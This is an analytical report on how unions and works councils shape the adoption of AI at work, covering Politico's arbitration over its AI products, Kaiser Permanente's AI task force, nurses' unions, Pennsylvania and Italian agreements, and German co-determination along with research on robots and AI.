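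The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This was more than the AI article guaranteed, since Politico could have offered to give 60 days' notice, bargain, and relaunch both products with editors checking them. It may have concluded that Report-Builder was not worth running if it had to pay people to read the reports.

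Enforcement took 21 months from the union's first grievance in August 2024, more than half the life of the contract. Report-Builder seems to have remained available for about 14 months. A bigger company with a more profitable tool might decide that 14 months of revenue was worth eventually losing the case, unless the arbitrator could also award damages.

### The clause or the errors?

Both tools worked badly, so Politico is a poor example of a union keeping out useful technology.

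Poor quality alone had not persuaded Politico to drop Report-Builder. Its deputy editor-in-chief conceded the errors in July 2025, and Politico still had the product the following spring. The clause forced the company to defend its tools before an arbitrator, which is probably why Report-Builder closed when it did. The errors made the union's case easier to win and meant that Politico had little to lose by giving up the products.

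Politico would have breached the notice requirement even if every summary had been free of errors. The convention opened on 19 August 2024, so Politico had to notify the union by 20 June. Notice was required only if the tool would change journalists' duties or might lead to layoffs, and an accurate tool would have met that condition more clearly because it could have taken over live coverage from reporters.

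### An accurate tool after proper notice

Suppose Politico had built an accurate version of Live Summaries and given notice on time. The union could have asked for more staff on the live desk, a label on each summary or a promise about jobs. Politico would have had to discuss these requests in good faith but could have refused them all. On the sixty-first day it could have launched the tool, and the journalists could not have struck over it. Since May 2025 it could also have laid people off because of the tool, if it had looked for alternatives, offered retraining where practicable and paid the extra ten weeks.

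The union would still have had the right to human oversight, and the cost of that depends on the product. If the software writes an update every five minutes during a four-hour debate, it produces 48 updates. An editor who spends two minutes on each needs 96 minutes, which adds little to the cost of a night's coverage. But if subscribers ask Report-Builder for 1,000 reports a day and an editor needs ten minutes for each, Politico has to pay for about 167 hours of editing a day, or 21 full-time editors. Requiring an editor to read everything would probably make Report-Builder too expensive to offer, though it would barely affect the debate updates.

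However, the contract does not define "human oversight". Politico could argue that checking a sample of reports is enough, and the argument would be stronger if the tool were accurate. An arbitrator who cannot add to the contract would have to decide what the phrase means as written, and might well rule against the union.

Disputes over AI tools that work properly may look more like one at the Tacoma News Tribune, in Washington state. Phillips, in *AI, meet CBA*, relays a report that the newspaper's owner, McClatchy, fed a reporter's feature about a dog in a motorcycle sidecar into a tool that rewrites articles for different lengths and audiences. The new version lacked the writer's style and byline. The complaint was about credit and writing quality, with no mention of factual errors, so a rule on accuracy would not have settled it.

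In November 2026 Politico began testing another way to sell AI access to its reporting, a connection that lets energy subscribers use its journalism inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A subscriber could presumably ask one of these assistants for much the same report that Report-Builder used to write. It is unclear whether the union contract's AI article covers this, because another company's software does the writing. Pearce (2026), in *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*, argues that media workers' greatest problem is their own employers' weakness relative to the technology platforms. If readers get their news from an AI assistant, a union contract with the publisher can govern only what the publisher supplies to that assistant.

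The test is due to run into early 2027, and the contract expires on 31 January. Unless the two sides extend or replace the contract, the union will lose its contractual right to take new disputes to arbitration, but its members will no longer be bound by the promise not to strike.

### Asking an arbitrator for a new term

On 17 August 2026, a three-member arbitration board refused to add an AI clause to the contract for 14,000 allied and paramedical employees at 57 Ontario hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). Their union, the Ontario Public Service Employees Union (OPSEU), wanted hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The board found no need to change the contract's existing article on technological change, which it considered broad enough to include AI.

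A grievance arbitrator, like Politico's, decides what an existing contract means and whether someone broke it. The Ontario board was instead conducting interest arbitration, in which outsiders write the terms of the next contract when the two sides cannot agree. Ontario uses this procedure for hospitals in place of strikes.

An interest board has far more power because it can write a new clause, but such boards tend to be cautious. They usually try to reproduce what the parties would have agreed to if a strike had been possible, and they expect whoever wants new wording to show a need for it. A union that wants early warning of AI will have little evidence of need until something has gone wrong, when the warning would come too late. OPSEU's proposal was also one of about 20 non-wage issues before the board.

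The ruling does help OPSEU. If a hospital brings in AI without following the article on technological change, the union can file a grievance and cite the board's reading of that article. But articles of this kind usually apply only to changes that affect staff, not to every anticipated use of AI. A hospital could therefore test a system for some time before it had to tell anyone. OPSEU can try again soon, because the agreement expires on 31 March 2027.

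American journalists without an AI clause can strike for one, as Hollywood's writers did. Poynter reported that 92% of union members at ProPublica, a non-profit investigative newsroom, voted to let their negotiators call a strike. Staff then stopped work for 24 hours in 2026, seeking protections on issues including AI and layoffs. In practice, most American journalists can neither enforce an AI clause nor strike for one, because only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review.

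### Newer newsroom clauses

Journalists at The Philadelphia Inquirer approved a three-year contract by 156 to 4 in the autumn of 2026. Judging by Editor & Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*, it is much more specific about AI than Politico's. The paper may not use realistic AI-generated images or video for editorial purposes, or use AI to imitate employees without their consent. Employees can take their names off AI-generated content. Union members must take part in developing, training and maintaining AI tools, and in creating or checking what the tools produce.

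The last of these rules deals with the weakness that Politico's management tried to exploit. A product that engineers built on their own, with no journalist checking its output, would clearly violate the Inquirer's contract. The rule requires a journalist to do the checking, whereas Politico's contract requires only a human. It also gives journalists a part in building a tool, but not a joint say in whether to have it, which health workers at Kaiser Permanente have sought.

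The Inquirer's approach has drawbacks. A newspaper that buys a cheap off-the-shelf program may have no way to involve its staff in developing it, so a strict reading could push the paper to build its own tools or go without. The requirement that union members create or check AI content also keeps that work in the newsroom even if the software becomes more reliable than the people checking it.

In September 2026, The Seattle Times and its union were still arguing over whose work an AI clause should protect. The company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026). The union picketed for a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, because the company's offer did not protect copy editors or photographers.

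## Kaiser Permanente: health workers' agreed role in AI decisions

In August 2025 Kaiser Permanente, a large American non-profit health insurer that also runs hospitals and clinics, agreed with some of its unions to involve workers when someone first identifies a problem that AI might solve. Politico's journalists, by contrast, got no chance to bargain over two AI products before the company launched them. The Kaiser agreement gives workers seats on a national task force and a way to propose tools themselves. It does not let them stop a tool, and there is no published evidence yet that it has changed one.

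The agreement covers about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Those covered include nurses, technicians, other professionals and service staff. Their unions bargain together as the Alliance of Health Care Unions. Other Kaiser staff belong to a rival group of unions, the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, or to unions outside both groups, such as the California Nurses Association (CNA).

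### The partnership and the strikes

Kaiser and many of its unions formed a partnership in 1997, after years of competitive pressure and strikes. One of its first big achievements was an agreement, still in force, that protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or brings in new technology. The agreement helped when Kaiser moved to electronic medical records. Since 2005 the partners have set up more than 3,500 "unit-based teams", in which managers and frontline staff from one department meet regularly to improve how they work. Kaiser Permanente (2019) credits the teams with successes such as shorter waits at a Sacramento pharmacy.

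*Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) gives the fullest account of the AI talks. Seventeen union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs before they argue over demands. Before the talks began, Kochan had urged both sides to involve workers in AI decisions, and Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on a draft of the study. The researchers had no access to management's private meetings. They clearly want the agreement to succeed, which makes their criticisms of it more persuasive.

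The partnership nearly broke down over pay soon after the two sides settled the AI terms. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025. In January 2026, nurses and other clinicians in one Alliance union, UNAC/UHCP, began a second strike in California and Hawaii, which lasted four weeks according to Kochan and colleagues and five according to Kaiser. Kaiser abandoned national talks and bargained with each local union instead. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026), the local talks produced 52 contracts with a 21.5% raise, the same raise Kaiser had offered in October. The two sides attached the AI terms to every local contract and promised to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss rebuilding the partnership.

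### What workers can and cannot do

The task force has ten members, five from each side. *AI and Technology* (2025), the contract text between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, has it discuss projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. The task force can bring in outside experts, identify training needs and recommend changes, but Kaiser does not have to follow the recommendations. Under the contract, these discussions do not replace local notice and bargaining over a tool's effects, so the unions did not give up any existing rights in exchange for their seats.

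The hardest argument was over when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when managers are still defining the problem and comparing solutions. Some managers thought it more realistic to involve workers at the start of implementation planning, after Kaiser had chosen the tool, because they said purchases were decentralised, often confidential and sometimes highly technical. One manager added that a contractual promise of involvement at inception would lead to many grievances, because ideas and pilots start all over the organisation and nobody could keep track of them all.

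The final wording provides for "timely communication" about technology that affects people's work, and makes employee input part of the technology's life cycle, which "may include" identifying the problem. This avoids the grievances the manager feared but gives an arbitrator little to enforce. Compliance with Politico's 60-day notice period was much easier to check.

Kaiser must tell the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance, but only "per local practice", and any dispute goes through the local contract. An earlier draft named hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action in its paragraph on ethics, but the negotiators moved those words to a list of topics that the task force may discuss. The unions also asked for an inventory of the AI Kaiser already uses, and managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Without one, the unions have to rely on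 managers or their own members to learn what to ask about.

The two sides also disagreed about whether staff could override software. Managers argued that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. The unions asked about their many members who have no professional licence but know their work well enough to see when a program is wrong. The compromise says that AI should complement "clinical judgment and professional practice" and that people should be able to intervene "as appropriate". Kochan and colleagues conclude that this part of the agreement does not set "clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails".

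The AI terms add no new job guarantee because the older layoff protection already applies. A joint fund pays for training, although some negotiators thought the fund was too slow for people whose jobs change quickly. The task force can identify the training that staff need, but other departments will design it.

### How a tool would pass through the agreement

No public account yet follows a real tool through these steps, so this example is invented. Ten nurses at an Oregon clinic each spend two hours a day answering patients' messages. Their unit-based team suggests using a program to draft the replies. The team enters the idea in the database where Kaiser tracks team projects. The clinic's managers find a suitable program and try it. The nurses notice that it overlooks symptoms patients mention in passing, and they ask for a feature to flag these symptoms. So far the agreement has let the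 nurses make suggestions, which managers could have rejected at any point.

If Kaiser also wants to use the program in Colorado, the project affects two markets and falls within the task force's scope. Suppose the union members persuade the task force to recommend that a nurse approve every reply. Kaiser's executives can reject this and let the program answer routine messages without a nurse's approval. The local unions can still bargain over the effects on workloads, and the layoff protection covers the nurses' jobs. If the program halves the time spent on messages, it frees ten hours a day at the first clinic, which is more than one full-time post. The AI terms do not cover whether Kaiser should use that time to lengthen appointments, see more patients or leave a vacancy unfilled.

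How ideas will get from the clinic to the task force is also undecided. The negotiators considered having the partnership's regional councils sort them, but thought the councils were too busy and too different from one another, so they left the task force to choose a body for the job. Some filter is essential, because if each of the 3,500 teams proposed one idea a year and the task force met monthly, it would face about 290 ideas per meeting.

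### Why Kaiser agreed

Managers at the talks spoke most often about wanting to evaluate, buy and introduce new technology faster. Some were wary of adding another joint committee because they had seen little value in existing ones. The unions replied that late consultation also caused delays, because staff then found the flaws after Kaiser had paid for the system. Both sides listed "accelerated" implementation among the outcomes they expect from the task force.

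Kaiser also needs its staff's knowledge and cooperation. The layoff protection makes the suggestion scheme more useful to management, because staff can propose tools without risking their jobs. Union representatives told managers that their personal relationships with staff could calm fears about AI, and managers seemed to accept this. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* presents this claim as a research finding, but Kochan and colleagues report only that the union side made it in the talks. Kaiser also gave up little in the agreement, since it kept its power to make every decision.

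It is too early to say whether Kaiser will get what it wants. The contract allows 120 days after ratification to set up the task force, or until roughly mid-August 2026. Kochan and colleagues, writing in July, described its launch as still ahead. In late September MIT Sloan reported that Kaiser was upgrading the project database so that staff everywhere could see AI pilots. Neither account identifies a tool that Kaiser adopted, changed or dropped because of the agreement. The closest evidence comes from the introduction of electronic medical records, when union members trained as "peer advisors" became trusted helpers for colleagues who struggled with the new system. That suggests involving workers can make a tool easier to introduce, but not that workers can change management's mind about whether to adopt it.

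### Nurses who want enforceable limits

Nurses' unions disagree about this approach. UNAC/UHCP, which led the long strike, told members in its *National Tentative Agreements* (2026) that frontline workers now "have a voice in technology decisions". CNA, which bargains for 25,000 Kaiser nurses and has stayed outside the partnership, relies on protest, contract rights and legislation. Its president, Cathy Kennedy, wants companies to show that an AI system is effective and fair before they use it on patients. CNA's Kaiser nurses struck for one day over AI in March 2026, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). The union began talks on a new contract that July.

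CNA can cite two tools that Kaiser stopped testing. In the summer of 2024, Kaiser began testing software that rated the empathy and tone of nurses on its advice lines. Nurses signed a petition against it, and Kaiser ended the test that November, though managers told union representatives that the program might return. CNA also says it stopped a pilot that would have used cameras in place of the staff who sit with confused patients.

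These cases are better evidence of influence than anything the task force has produced so far, but they do not prove that the protests worked. Kaiser would not answer questions about the tone software. One nurse said it graded calls wrongly "all the time", so Kaiser may have dropped it for being inaccurate, or the test may have ended as planned.

CNA's contract already requires Kaiser to give notice of new technology, but the union says Kaiser sometimes fails to do so. CNA asks nurses to report any AI they come across. The Coalition runs a similar campaign, even though it belongs to the partnership and has its own committee on AI. Its unions complain that managers too often introduce AI without notice or workers' input. This is a bad sign for the Alliance, because a committee can't discuss tools it doesn't know about.

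Nurses also want protection when they disagree with software. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,000 nurses by National Nurses United, CNA's national affiliate, two thirds said their own assessment had at some point differed from a computer's prediction. The survey does not show who was right, and nurses who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. But The Markup spoke to a nurse who had seen colleagues receive lower performance scores for overriding software recommendations. If that is accurate, a licence is not enough protection, because it makes nurses answerable for their decisions without preventing employers from marking them down for those decisions. In 2026 California legislators considered a bill that would ban retaliation against doctors and nurses who override automated recommendations, and would require health providers to give staff an annual inventory of their automated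 systems.

Staffing ratios, which nurses' unions have long campaigned for, are a blunter limit. California law limits the number of patients each hospital nurse can care for, and on an ordinary medical or surgical ward the limit is five. Even if software made it safe for a nurse to look after six patients, the hospital would still need one nurse for every five. This removes much of the financial reason to use AI to give each nurse more patients. It also carries the same risk of waste as the dockworkers' rule of one operator per crane. Ward ratios do not help advice nurses, who work by telephone.

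Kaiser says that it uses AI with human oversight and puts patient safety first, but its therapists' union is unconvinced. In a fact sheet, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (2026) accuses Kaiser of seeking contract terms that would take away clinicians' say in how it provides care and prepare the way for layoffs and "AI-based protocols". This is one side's description of proposals still under negotiation, but it shows why a promise of consultation may not satisfy staff who expect their employer to use AI against them.

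### Advice, bargaining over effects, and consent

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, researchers and civil-society groups, has documented two agreements that are useful for comparison. One covers nearly 10,000 Pennsylvania state employees in SEIU Local 668, many of whom handle benefit claims. The other covers an Italian call-centre company. Suppose an employer in each setting wanted to introduce software that scores staff's tone of voice, and the union objected.

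| Workers' right | What the union can do | If the two sides still disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice, as on Kaiser's task force | Question executives and recommend changes | The employer can use the software |
| Impact bargaining, as in Kaiser's local talks | Negotiate over the consequences, such as whether a low score can lead to discipline | The employer can generally go ahead once it has bargained in good faith |
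| Consent, as in Italian law on remote monitoring | Refuse, or agree on conditions | The employer needs permission from the labour inspectorate |

Employers can offer workers even less than an advisory role with some influence. In a June 2026 draft, Harvard University (2026) proposed to keep "sole discretion" over AI, let the union raise concerns at a committee, and bargain only where federal law requires it. Unions worry that a seat on a committee will replace their right to bargain, so contract language published by ISEA (2026), an Iowa teachers' union, states that its AI committee is only advisory and does not limit the union's bargaining or grievance rights.

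Pennsylvania's agreement combines advice with a few firm rules. In March 2025 Governor Josh Shapiro published a letter with eight commitments on AI, and the state signed a binding side letter with the union, according to Partnership on AI's *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*. The side letter sets up a joint group of employees and managers and requires people to "oversee, review, and guide" what generative AI produces. It also defines a public employee as a person, which would make it harder for the state to count a program as one. Miller and Conti-Cook, who advised the union, write in *Bargaining Victory* (2025) that the agreement has no end date.

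Miller and Conti-Cook describe the joint group as a worker board that will oversee the use of AI. The state describes it more modestly, as a way to give employees a greater voice. The governor's letter, quoted in Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025), promises that the state will not adopt AI "with the agenda of substituting Commonwealth employees", but this is not a firm guarantee of jobs. The state could adopt AI to save time, later find that it needs fewer people, and still claim to have kept the promise. Steve Catanese, the union's president, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI*, 2026) that the protections are not "fully guaranteed forever".

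Pennsylvania, unlike Kaiser so far, reports a case in which workers influenced a system. Members of the joint group discussed how AI could help caseworkers, and the state says it used their input in improving COMPASS, its online benefits system. The improvements are meant to speed up application processing and reduce errors in food assistance, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Expands Safe and Responsible AI Across State Government*. The state does not say which changes the caseworkers asked for or whether errors fell.

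The agreement has not prevented rapid adoption. The number of state employees using generative AI rose from 175 in the pilot to more than 3,000, and the state says it has cut no jobs as a result. Pilot users reported saving an average of 95 minutes a day, about a fifth of a 7.5-hour working day. If later users saved similar amounts of time, the state will eventually have to choose between better service and fewer staff.

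The Italian union SLC-CGIL had a stronger legal position. Before installing equipment that could monitor staff remotely, an employer in Italy must reach an agreement with staff representatives or get permission from the labour inspectorate. Tools that staff need for their work are exempt, so unions and employers can dispute whether the rule covers AI that both assists staff and could monitor them. German works councils have a comparable right to decide jointly with the employer on monitoring equipment. In March 2025, SLC-CGIL and two other unions used the Italian law as leverage to negotiate terms with Konecta Italia, which handles customer calls for other companies, over Agent Assist, an AI tool that helps staff as they work.

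Konecta may not use Agent Assist to discipline, evaluate or remotely monitor staff, according to the unions' account of the deal, *Comunicato Konecta* (SLC-CGIL, FISTel-CISL and UILCOM-UIL, 2025). Only the tool's suppliers may see the conversations it generates, so managers cannot easily use them to judge staff. A committee with eight members from each side checks compliance. These limits are much more specific than Kaiser's, though the agreement was only a 12-month trial. Peruzzi (2025), in *Governare l'IA nei luoghi di lavoro*, criticises other Italian agreements of this type, which often have vague duties to inform staff and inadequate rules on human oversight.

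Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* reports that SLC-CGIL's leaders did not think they could keep AI out, but believed a union could still help govern a tool it could not stop. They also said that job losses are harder to guard against than surveillance. Konecta's staff soon faced that risk. In December 2025 the company said its volume of work had fallen by about 10%, because customers were using apps and self-service and automated phone menus had improved. It planned to close two of its three sites in Piedmont and move the work to Turin, affecting about 1,000 people, according to SLC-CGIL, FISTel-CISL and UILCOM-UIL's *Comunicato Konecta incontro ex art. 1* (2025).

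There is no evidence that Agent Assist caused the closures. The unions had won control over how Konecta used AI to monitor its staff, but they had no say over the apps that let customers avoid calling. By the end of March 2026, more than 170 employees had agreed to leave, according to Eurofound's *Konecta, Internal restructuring in Italy* (2026).

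## German works councils: a legal say over workplace technology

Germany's elected works councils cannot call strikes or negotiate wages, but an employer that wants to use software capable of monitoring staff must get the council's agreement or have a neutral committee settle the terms. Konecta's unions in Italy got their leverage from a similar right over monitoring equipment.

Germany also has some of the best evidence on how worker power affects technology. Roughly 40% of its employees work in a plant with a council, so researchers can compare plants with and without councils that bought similar machines. So far they have done this for factory robots but not for AI.

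### Rights over an AI system

The Works Constitution Act lets employees elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, lists 14 sets of rights that an AI project may trigger. Some only entitle the council to information. While the employer is still planning a system, it must tell the council what the system does, what it is for and how it will affect staff. Otherwise, the council can go to the labour court.

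A works council may not understand the information it receives. In May 2021 the German parliament approved a law that lets councils call in an expert to assess AI, according to Digital Policy Alert. The employer pays the expert.

Co-determination, the right to decide a matter jointly with the employer, goes much further. It applies to technical equipment intended to monitor employees' conduct or performance. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021) explains that the Federal Labour Court has long required only that the equipment be suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An AI assistant that records who asked it what, and when, meets this test even if no manager looks at the record. Most office software keeps such records, so the rule, written in the early 1970s, now covers a great deal of office AI.

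A Hamburg case from January 2024 shows a limit of this right. A company let its staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, and its works council asked the labour court to stop this. The court refused, partly because the employer could not see what staff typed. The council would have had a much stronger case if the company had bought accounts whose logs managers could read.

An employer also needs the council's consent to any guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss. A program that filters staff for redundancy may fall under this rule, according to Covington, but a general assistant such as Microsoft Copilot usually would not.

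If the two sides cannot agree on a matter of co-determination, either can take it to a conciliation committee. Under the Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English, each side appoints the same number of members, and the two sides agree on an independent chair. If they cannot agree, the labour court appoints one. The chair does not take part in the first vote. If it is tied, the members discuss the matter again and the chair joins the second vote, so the chair often decides the outcome. The employer pays the committee's costs.

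| Matter | Council's right | If the two sides cannot agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A planned AI system and its effects on work | Information and consultation | The employer can go ahead once it has informed and consulted the council |
| Software able to monitor staff, or rules on how staff must use AI | Co-determination | The conciliation committee decides |
| Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss | Co-determination | The conciliation committee decides |
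| A major restructuring because of AI | Consultation and negotiation | The employer can go ahead after negotiating |
| Compensation for staff whom the restructuring harms | Co-determination | The conciliation committee decides |

### An agreement for an AI assistant, step by step

Employers and councils usually put their terms in a works agreement, a written contract that applies to the whole workforce. The Act sets no deadline for negotiating one. In a hypothetical example, an insurer with 600 employees wants to give them all an AI assistant that drafts letters and summarises documents.

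In the first four weeks, the insurer describes its plan and hands over the supplier's documents, and the council finds an expert. The expert then spends four weeks examining the system and reports that an administrator can see how often each employee uses the assistant and search what they have typed. The insurer therefore needs the council's agreement. The insurer could have saved some of this time by preparing a technical briefing before the talks, as the CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) advises.

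Sixty volunteers then try the assistant for 12 weeks under a temporary agreement that bars managers from reading the logs. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, took a similar approach with its own 2,500 employees. Staff tried AI together in a protected setting before the union made binding agreements, according to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*. The agreements are meant to encourage more AI use in general but rule it out for some purposes.

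The two sides spend the next eight weeks on the final text. They can start from published guides to such agreements, including *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026) from Bitkom, the digital industry's association, and *Künstliche Intelligenz* from the union IG Metall. The insurer promises not to use the assistant's records to assess or discipline anyone. Two named administrators may open the logs to investigate a security breach, and the system deletes the logs after 30 days. Every employee gets half a day of training.

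The hardest clause concerns later changes, because suppliers add functions every few months. The CHRO Association tells employers to write agreements for categories of AI use instead of named products. If the category is "drafting and summarising text", the insurer can switch to a better assistant without renegotiating. The council will want a definition narrow enough to exclude, for example, a new function that scores the tone of each employee's letters.

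The insurer can switch the assistant on for everyone after 28 weeks. Either side can cancel the agreement with three months' notice, but the terms on monitoring stay in force even after the agreement ends, until a new agreement or a committee ruling replaces them.

Suppose the assistant is worth €100 per employee per month after the licence fee, or €60,000 a month for the whole firm. If the insurer would have spent 16 of the 28 weeks on a pilot and security checks anyway, the council delayed the rollout by 12 weeks, which cost about €165,000. Another 12 weeks before a conciliation committee would double that, not counting the committee's fees. Neither delay would stop the insurer from buying a tool worth €720,000 a year. The process is a bigger burden when a tool is useful for only a short time, or when a small firm has to pay the same expert to examine a system for 60 people.

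### Less than a veto

Works councils can delay a tool and influence the terms of its use. An employer cannot introduce monitoring software on its own, and if it tries, a court may order it to suspend the system. The CHRO Association tells its members, who run human resources departments, that works councils hold "a veto, not just a voice", but the conciliation committee can overrule the council. The committee must consider the interests of the business as well as those of the staff, so a council that refused to allow any AI assistant would probably lose. Works councils still have more power than most American unions, because a neutral chair, not the employer, makes the final decision in a deadlock.

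Councils have less power over job cuts. If the insurer later closes its correspondence department because the assistant writes the letters, it must negotiate the closure with the council but can go ahead without the council's consent. The council can insist on a social plan, which compensates staff who lose out, and the committee can impose one. Setting aside Germany's separate rules on mass dismissal, the council can make job cuts more expensive but cannot forbid them, and a moderate added cost is usually less wasteful than a ban.

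A works agreement may not cover pay that collective agreements set or normally set, unless the collective agreement allows it. A council therefore cannot ask for a 5% raise in return for accepting a program. This should reduce hold-up, since the council cannot openly claim a share of the savings. But councils have some indirect influence on pay. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, point out that councils can negotiate over which pay grade a worker belongs in, and that employers who need a council's cooperation on one matter have a reason to be generous on another.

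### What robots did in plants with and without councils

Findeisen and colleagues linked a survey of about 15,000 German workplaces to official records of their employees' careers. The 2019 survey included questions about robots, so they could identify plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They followed production workers aged 25 to 60 who had been at their plant for at least two years before it installed robots.

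They matched each of these workers with a similar one in a plant that had no robots. The two workers were of the same sex, had the same type of contract, broad occupation and industry, and had similar pay and experience. Their plants were similar in size, and either both had a council or neither did. The final sample contained 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

People tend to stay longer in plants with councils whether or not the plant buys robots, so comparing only robot-buying plants would be misleading. Findeisen and colleagues measured the effect of robots separately in plants with and without councils, then compared the two effects. Suppose that, in plants with councils, 91% of workers are still there after three years if the plant bought robots and 87% if it did not, while in plants without councils the figure is 88% either way. Robots would have raised retention by 4 percentage points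 in plants with councils and not at all in the others, so the difference associated with councils would be 4 points.

Those percentages are illustrative, but 4 points is about what Findeisen and colleagues found. Robots also made workers in plants without a council about 1 percentage point less likely to have a job anywhere, but did not change overall employment for workers in plants with a council.

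Works councils helped younger and older workers stay at their plants to a similar extent, but staying mattered more for older workers because younger people who left usually found other jobs. Three years after their plant adopted robots, workers aged 55 and over in plants without councils were about 3 percentage points less likely to be employed. Councils raised older workers' employment by about 2 percentage points.

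Councils made no difference to average pay, but they raised pay by about 3.5% for workers in routine manual jobs, which robots can most easily take over. Councils largely protected these workers from the pay cuts that their counterparts took in plants without one. Older workers' pay also appears to have been higher with a council, but that estimate is imprecise. Both results cover only people who stayed at their plants.

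The effect on retention appeared only where workers were easy to replace. Findeisen and colleagues compared vacancies with job seekers in each plant's occupations and region. In the quarter of plants with the most job seekers per vacancy, a council helped workers keep their jobs after the plant adopted robots. Among the other plants, those with and without councils kept similar shares of their workers, presumably because employers who struggle to recruit avoid losing people anyway. Councils therefore seem to matter most to workers who have little bargaining power of their own.

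The job security came partly at the expense of outsiders. Robot-buying plants with councils hired fewer new people than those without, although total employment changed by about the same amount in both. This supports the critics' claim that protecting existing staff leaves fewer vacancies, but not the claim that it makes firms shrink.

### Better robots, or different plants?

Findeisen and colleagues also found that plants with works councils were no less likely to adopt robots than plants without them, and had about as many robots per worker. But the plants with councils appeared to buy better robots. The share of their robots that worked behind safety fences was 17 percentage points higher, and fenced robots tend to be larger and more productive than the cheaper models that work beside people.

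Plants with councils also trained more of their staff. Before they installed robots, the share of workers in training each year was about 5 percentage points higher than in plants without councils. The gap rose to almost 15 points around the time of installation, then fell to 7. Output per worker was about 12% higher in plants with councils before adoption and 30% higher afterwards.

Findeisen and colleagues suggest that works councils make it more expensive to displace workers, and so discourage "so-so automation", which replaces people for little gain in productivity. This would explain why plants with councils have better robots, but it should also mean that they have fewer, which the study did not find. Perhaps the plants replaced cheap projects with better ones instead of cancelling them. It is also debatable whether fenced robots are better for workers, since these robots need less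 human help.

The figures on plants are much weaker evidence than those on workers. They come from fewer than 300 plants, and Findeisen and colleagues present them as descriptive. The estimates of the gaps in training and productivity before adoption were too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it is not certain that either gap widened.

The results on individual workers are stronger, but councils were not assigned to plants at random. A plant has a council only if its employees elect one, and plants with councils are on average larger and more productive and pay higher wages. Matching workers and adjusting for plant size deals with some of these differences, but it cannot rule out that plants with councils buy robots for different reasons, such as to expand rather than to cut costs. To test this, Findeisen and colleagues controlled for investment in property and computers, and still found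 an effect on retention, though it was less precise. Union contracts could also explain part of the effect, because they are more common in plants with councils.

The number of workers also makes the study look more precise than it is. Only about 215 plants in the survey were new adopters, and about 90 of them had a council. How well a plant does affects everyone who works there, so a few unusual plants could strongly influence the result.

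### From factory robots to office AI

A robot arrives on a known date, costs a lot and does a fairly narrow job. An AI assistant may arrive as an update to software the firm already has, and staff may have been using something similar on their phones for months. The firm can often cancel the assistant. The assistant also improves after the firm buys it, so a works council that approved a tool for drafting letters may find a year later that the tool can handle whole cases.

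Councils have more formal power over office AI than over many robots, because software that records what people do falls under co-determination. But that power is strongest over monitoring and less useful against job losses. Councils have few ways to stop an employer from using AI to avoid hiring. The robot study also covers years when German employers were hiring. If AI made office workers easier to replace, councils might matter more, as the results for plants with many job seekers suggest, but employers might also fight them harder.

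### What surveys show about AI

The best direct evidence on councils and AI comes from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) reports telephone surveys of managers at 385 firms in 2024 and 440 in 2025. The surveys also covered council members at 224 of these firms in 2024 and 233 in 2025. The firms had at least 50 employees and came from manufacturing, energy and services where AI seemed most useful.

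The share of firms using AI in regular operations rose from 50% to 62%, and another 12% had a pilot in 2025. The two surveys mostly covered different firms, which may account for some of the increase. Among the 160 firms that took part in both, use rose from 30% to 41% in research and development but only from 45% to 49% in IT. Every firm had a works council, so councils do not generally keep AI out. The surveys cannot show whether these firms would have adopted AI faster without a council.

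Many councils do not use their legal rights, or do not get them in practice. In 2025, 53% said they took part in introducing new technology, but only 35% were consulted while the firm was still planning it. Just 17% had used their right to an outside expert on AI, hardly more than the year before. Only 37% said management gave them enough information to understand the firm's AI, up from 25%. The share of council members reporting a dispute with management over which software counts as AI rose from 22% to 28%. The definition matters because the employer may have to pay for an expert when the firm uses AI.

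Agreements on AI are still uncommon but are spreading fast. Four firms had one in 2024 and 31 had one in 2025, about 13% of the firms where researchers interviewed the council that year. Among firms in both surveys, the number rose from 2 to 12, so the increase is not just due to a change in which firms were surveyed. Firms without a separate AI agreement may still have rules on AI in a general IT agreement.

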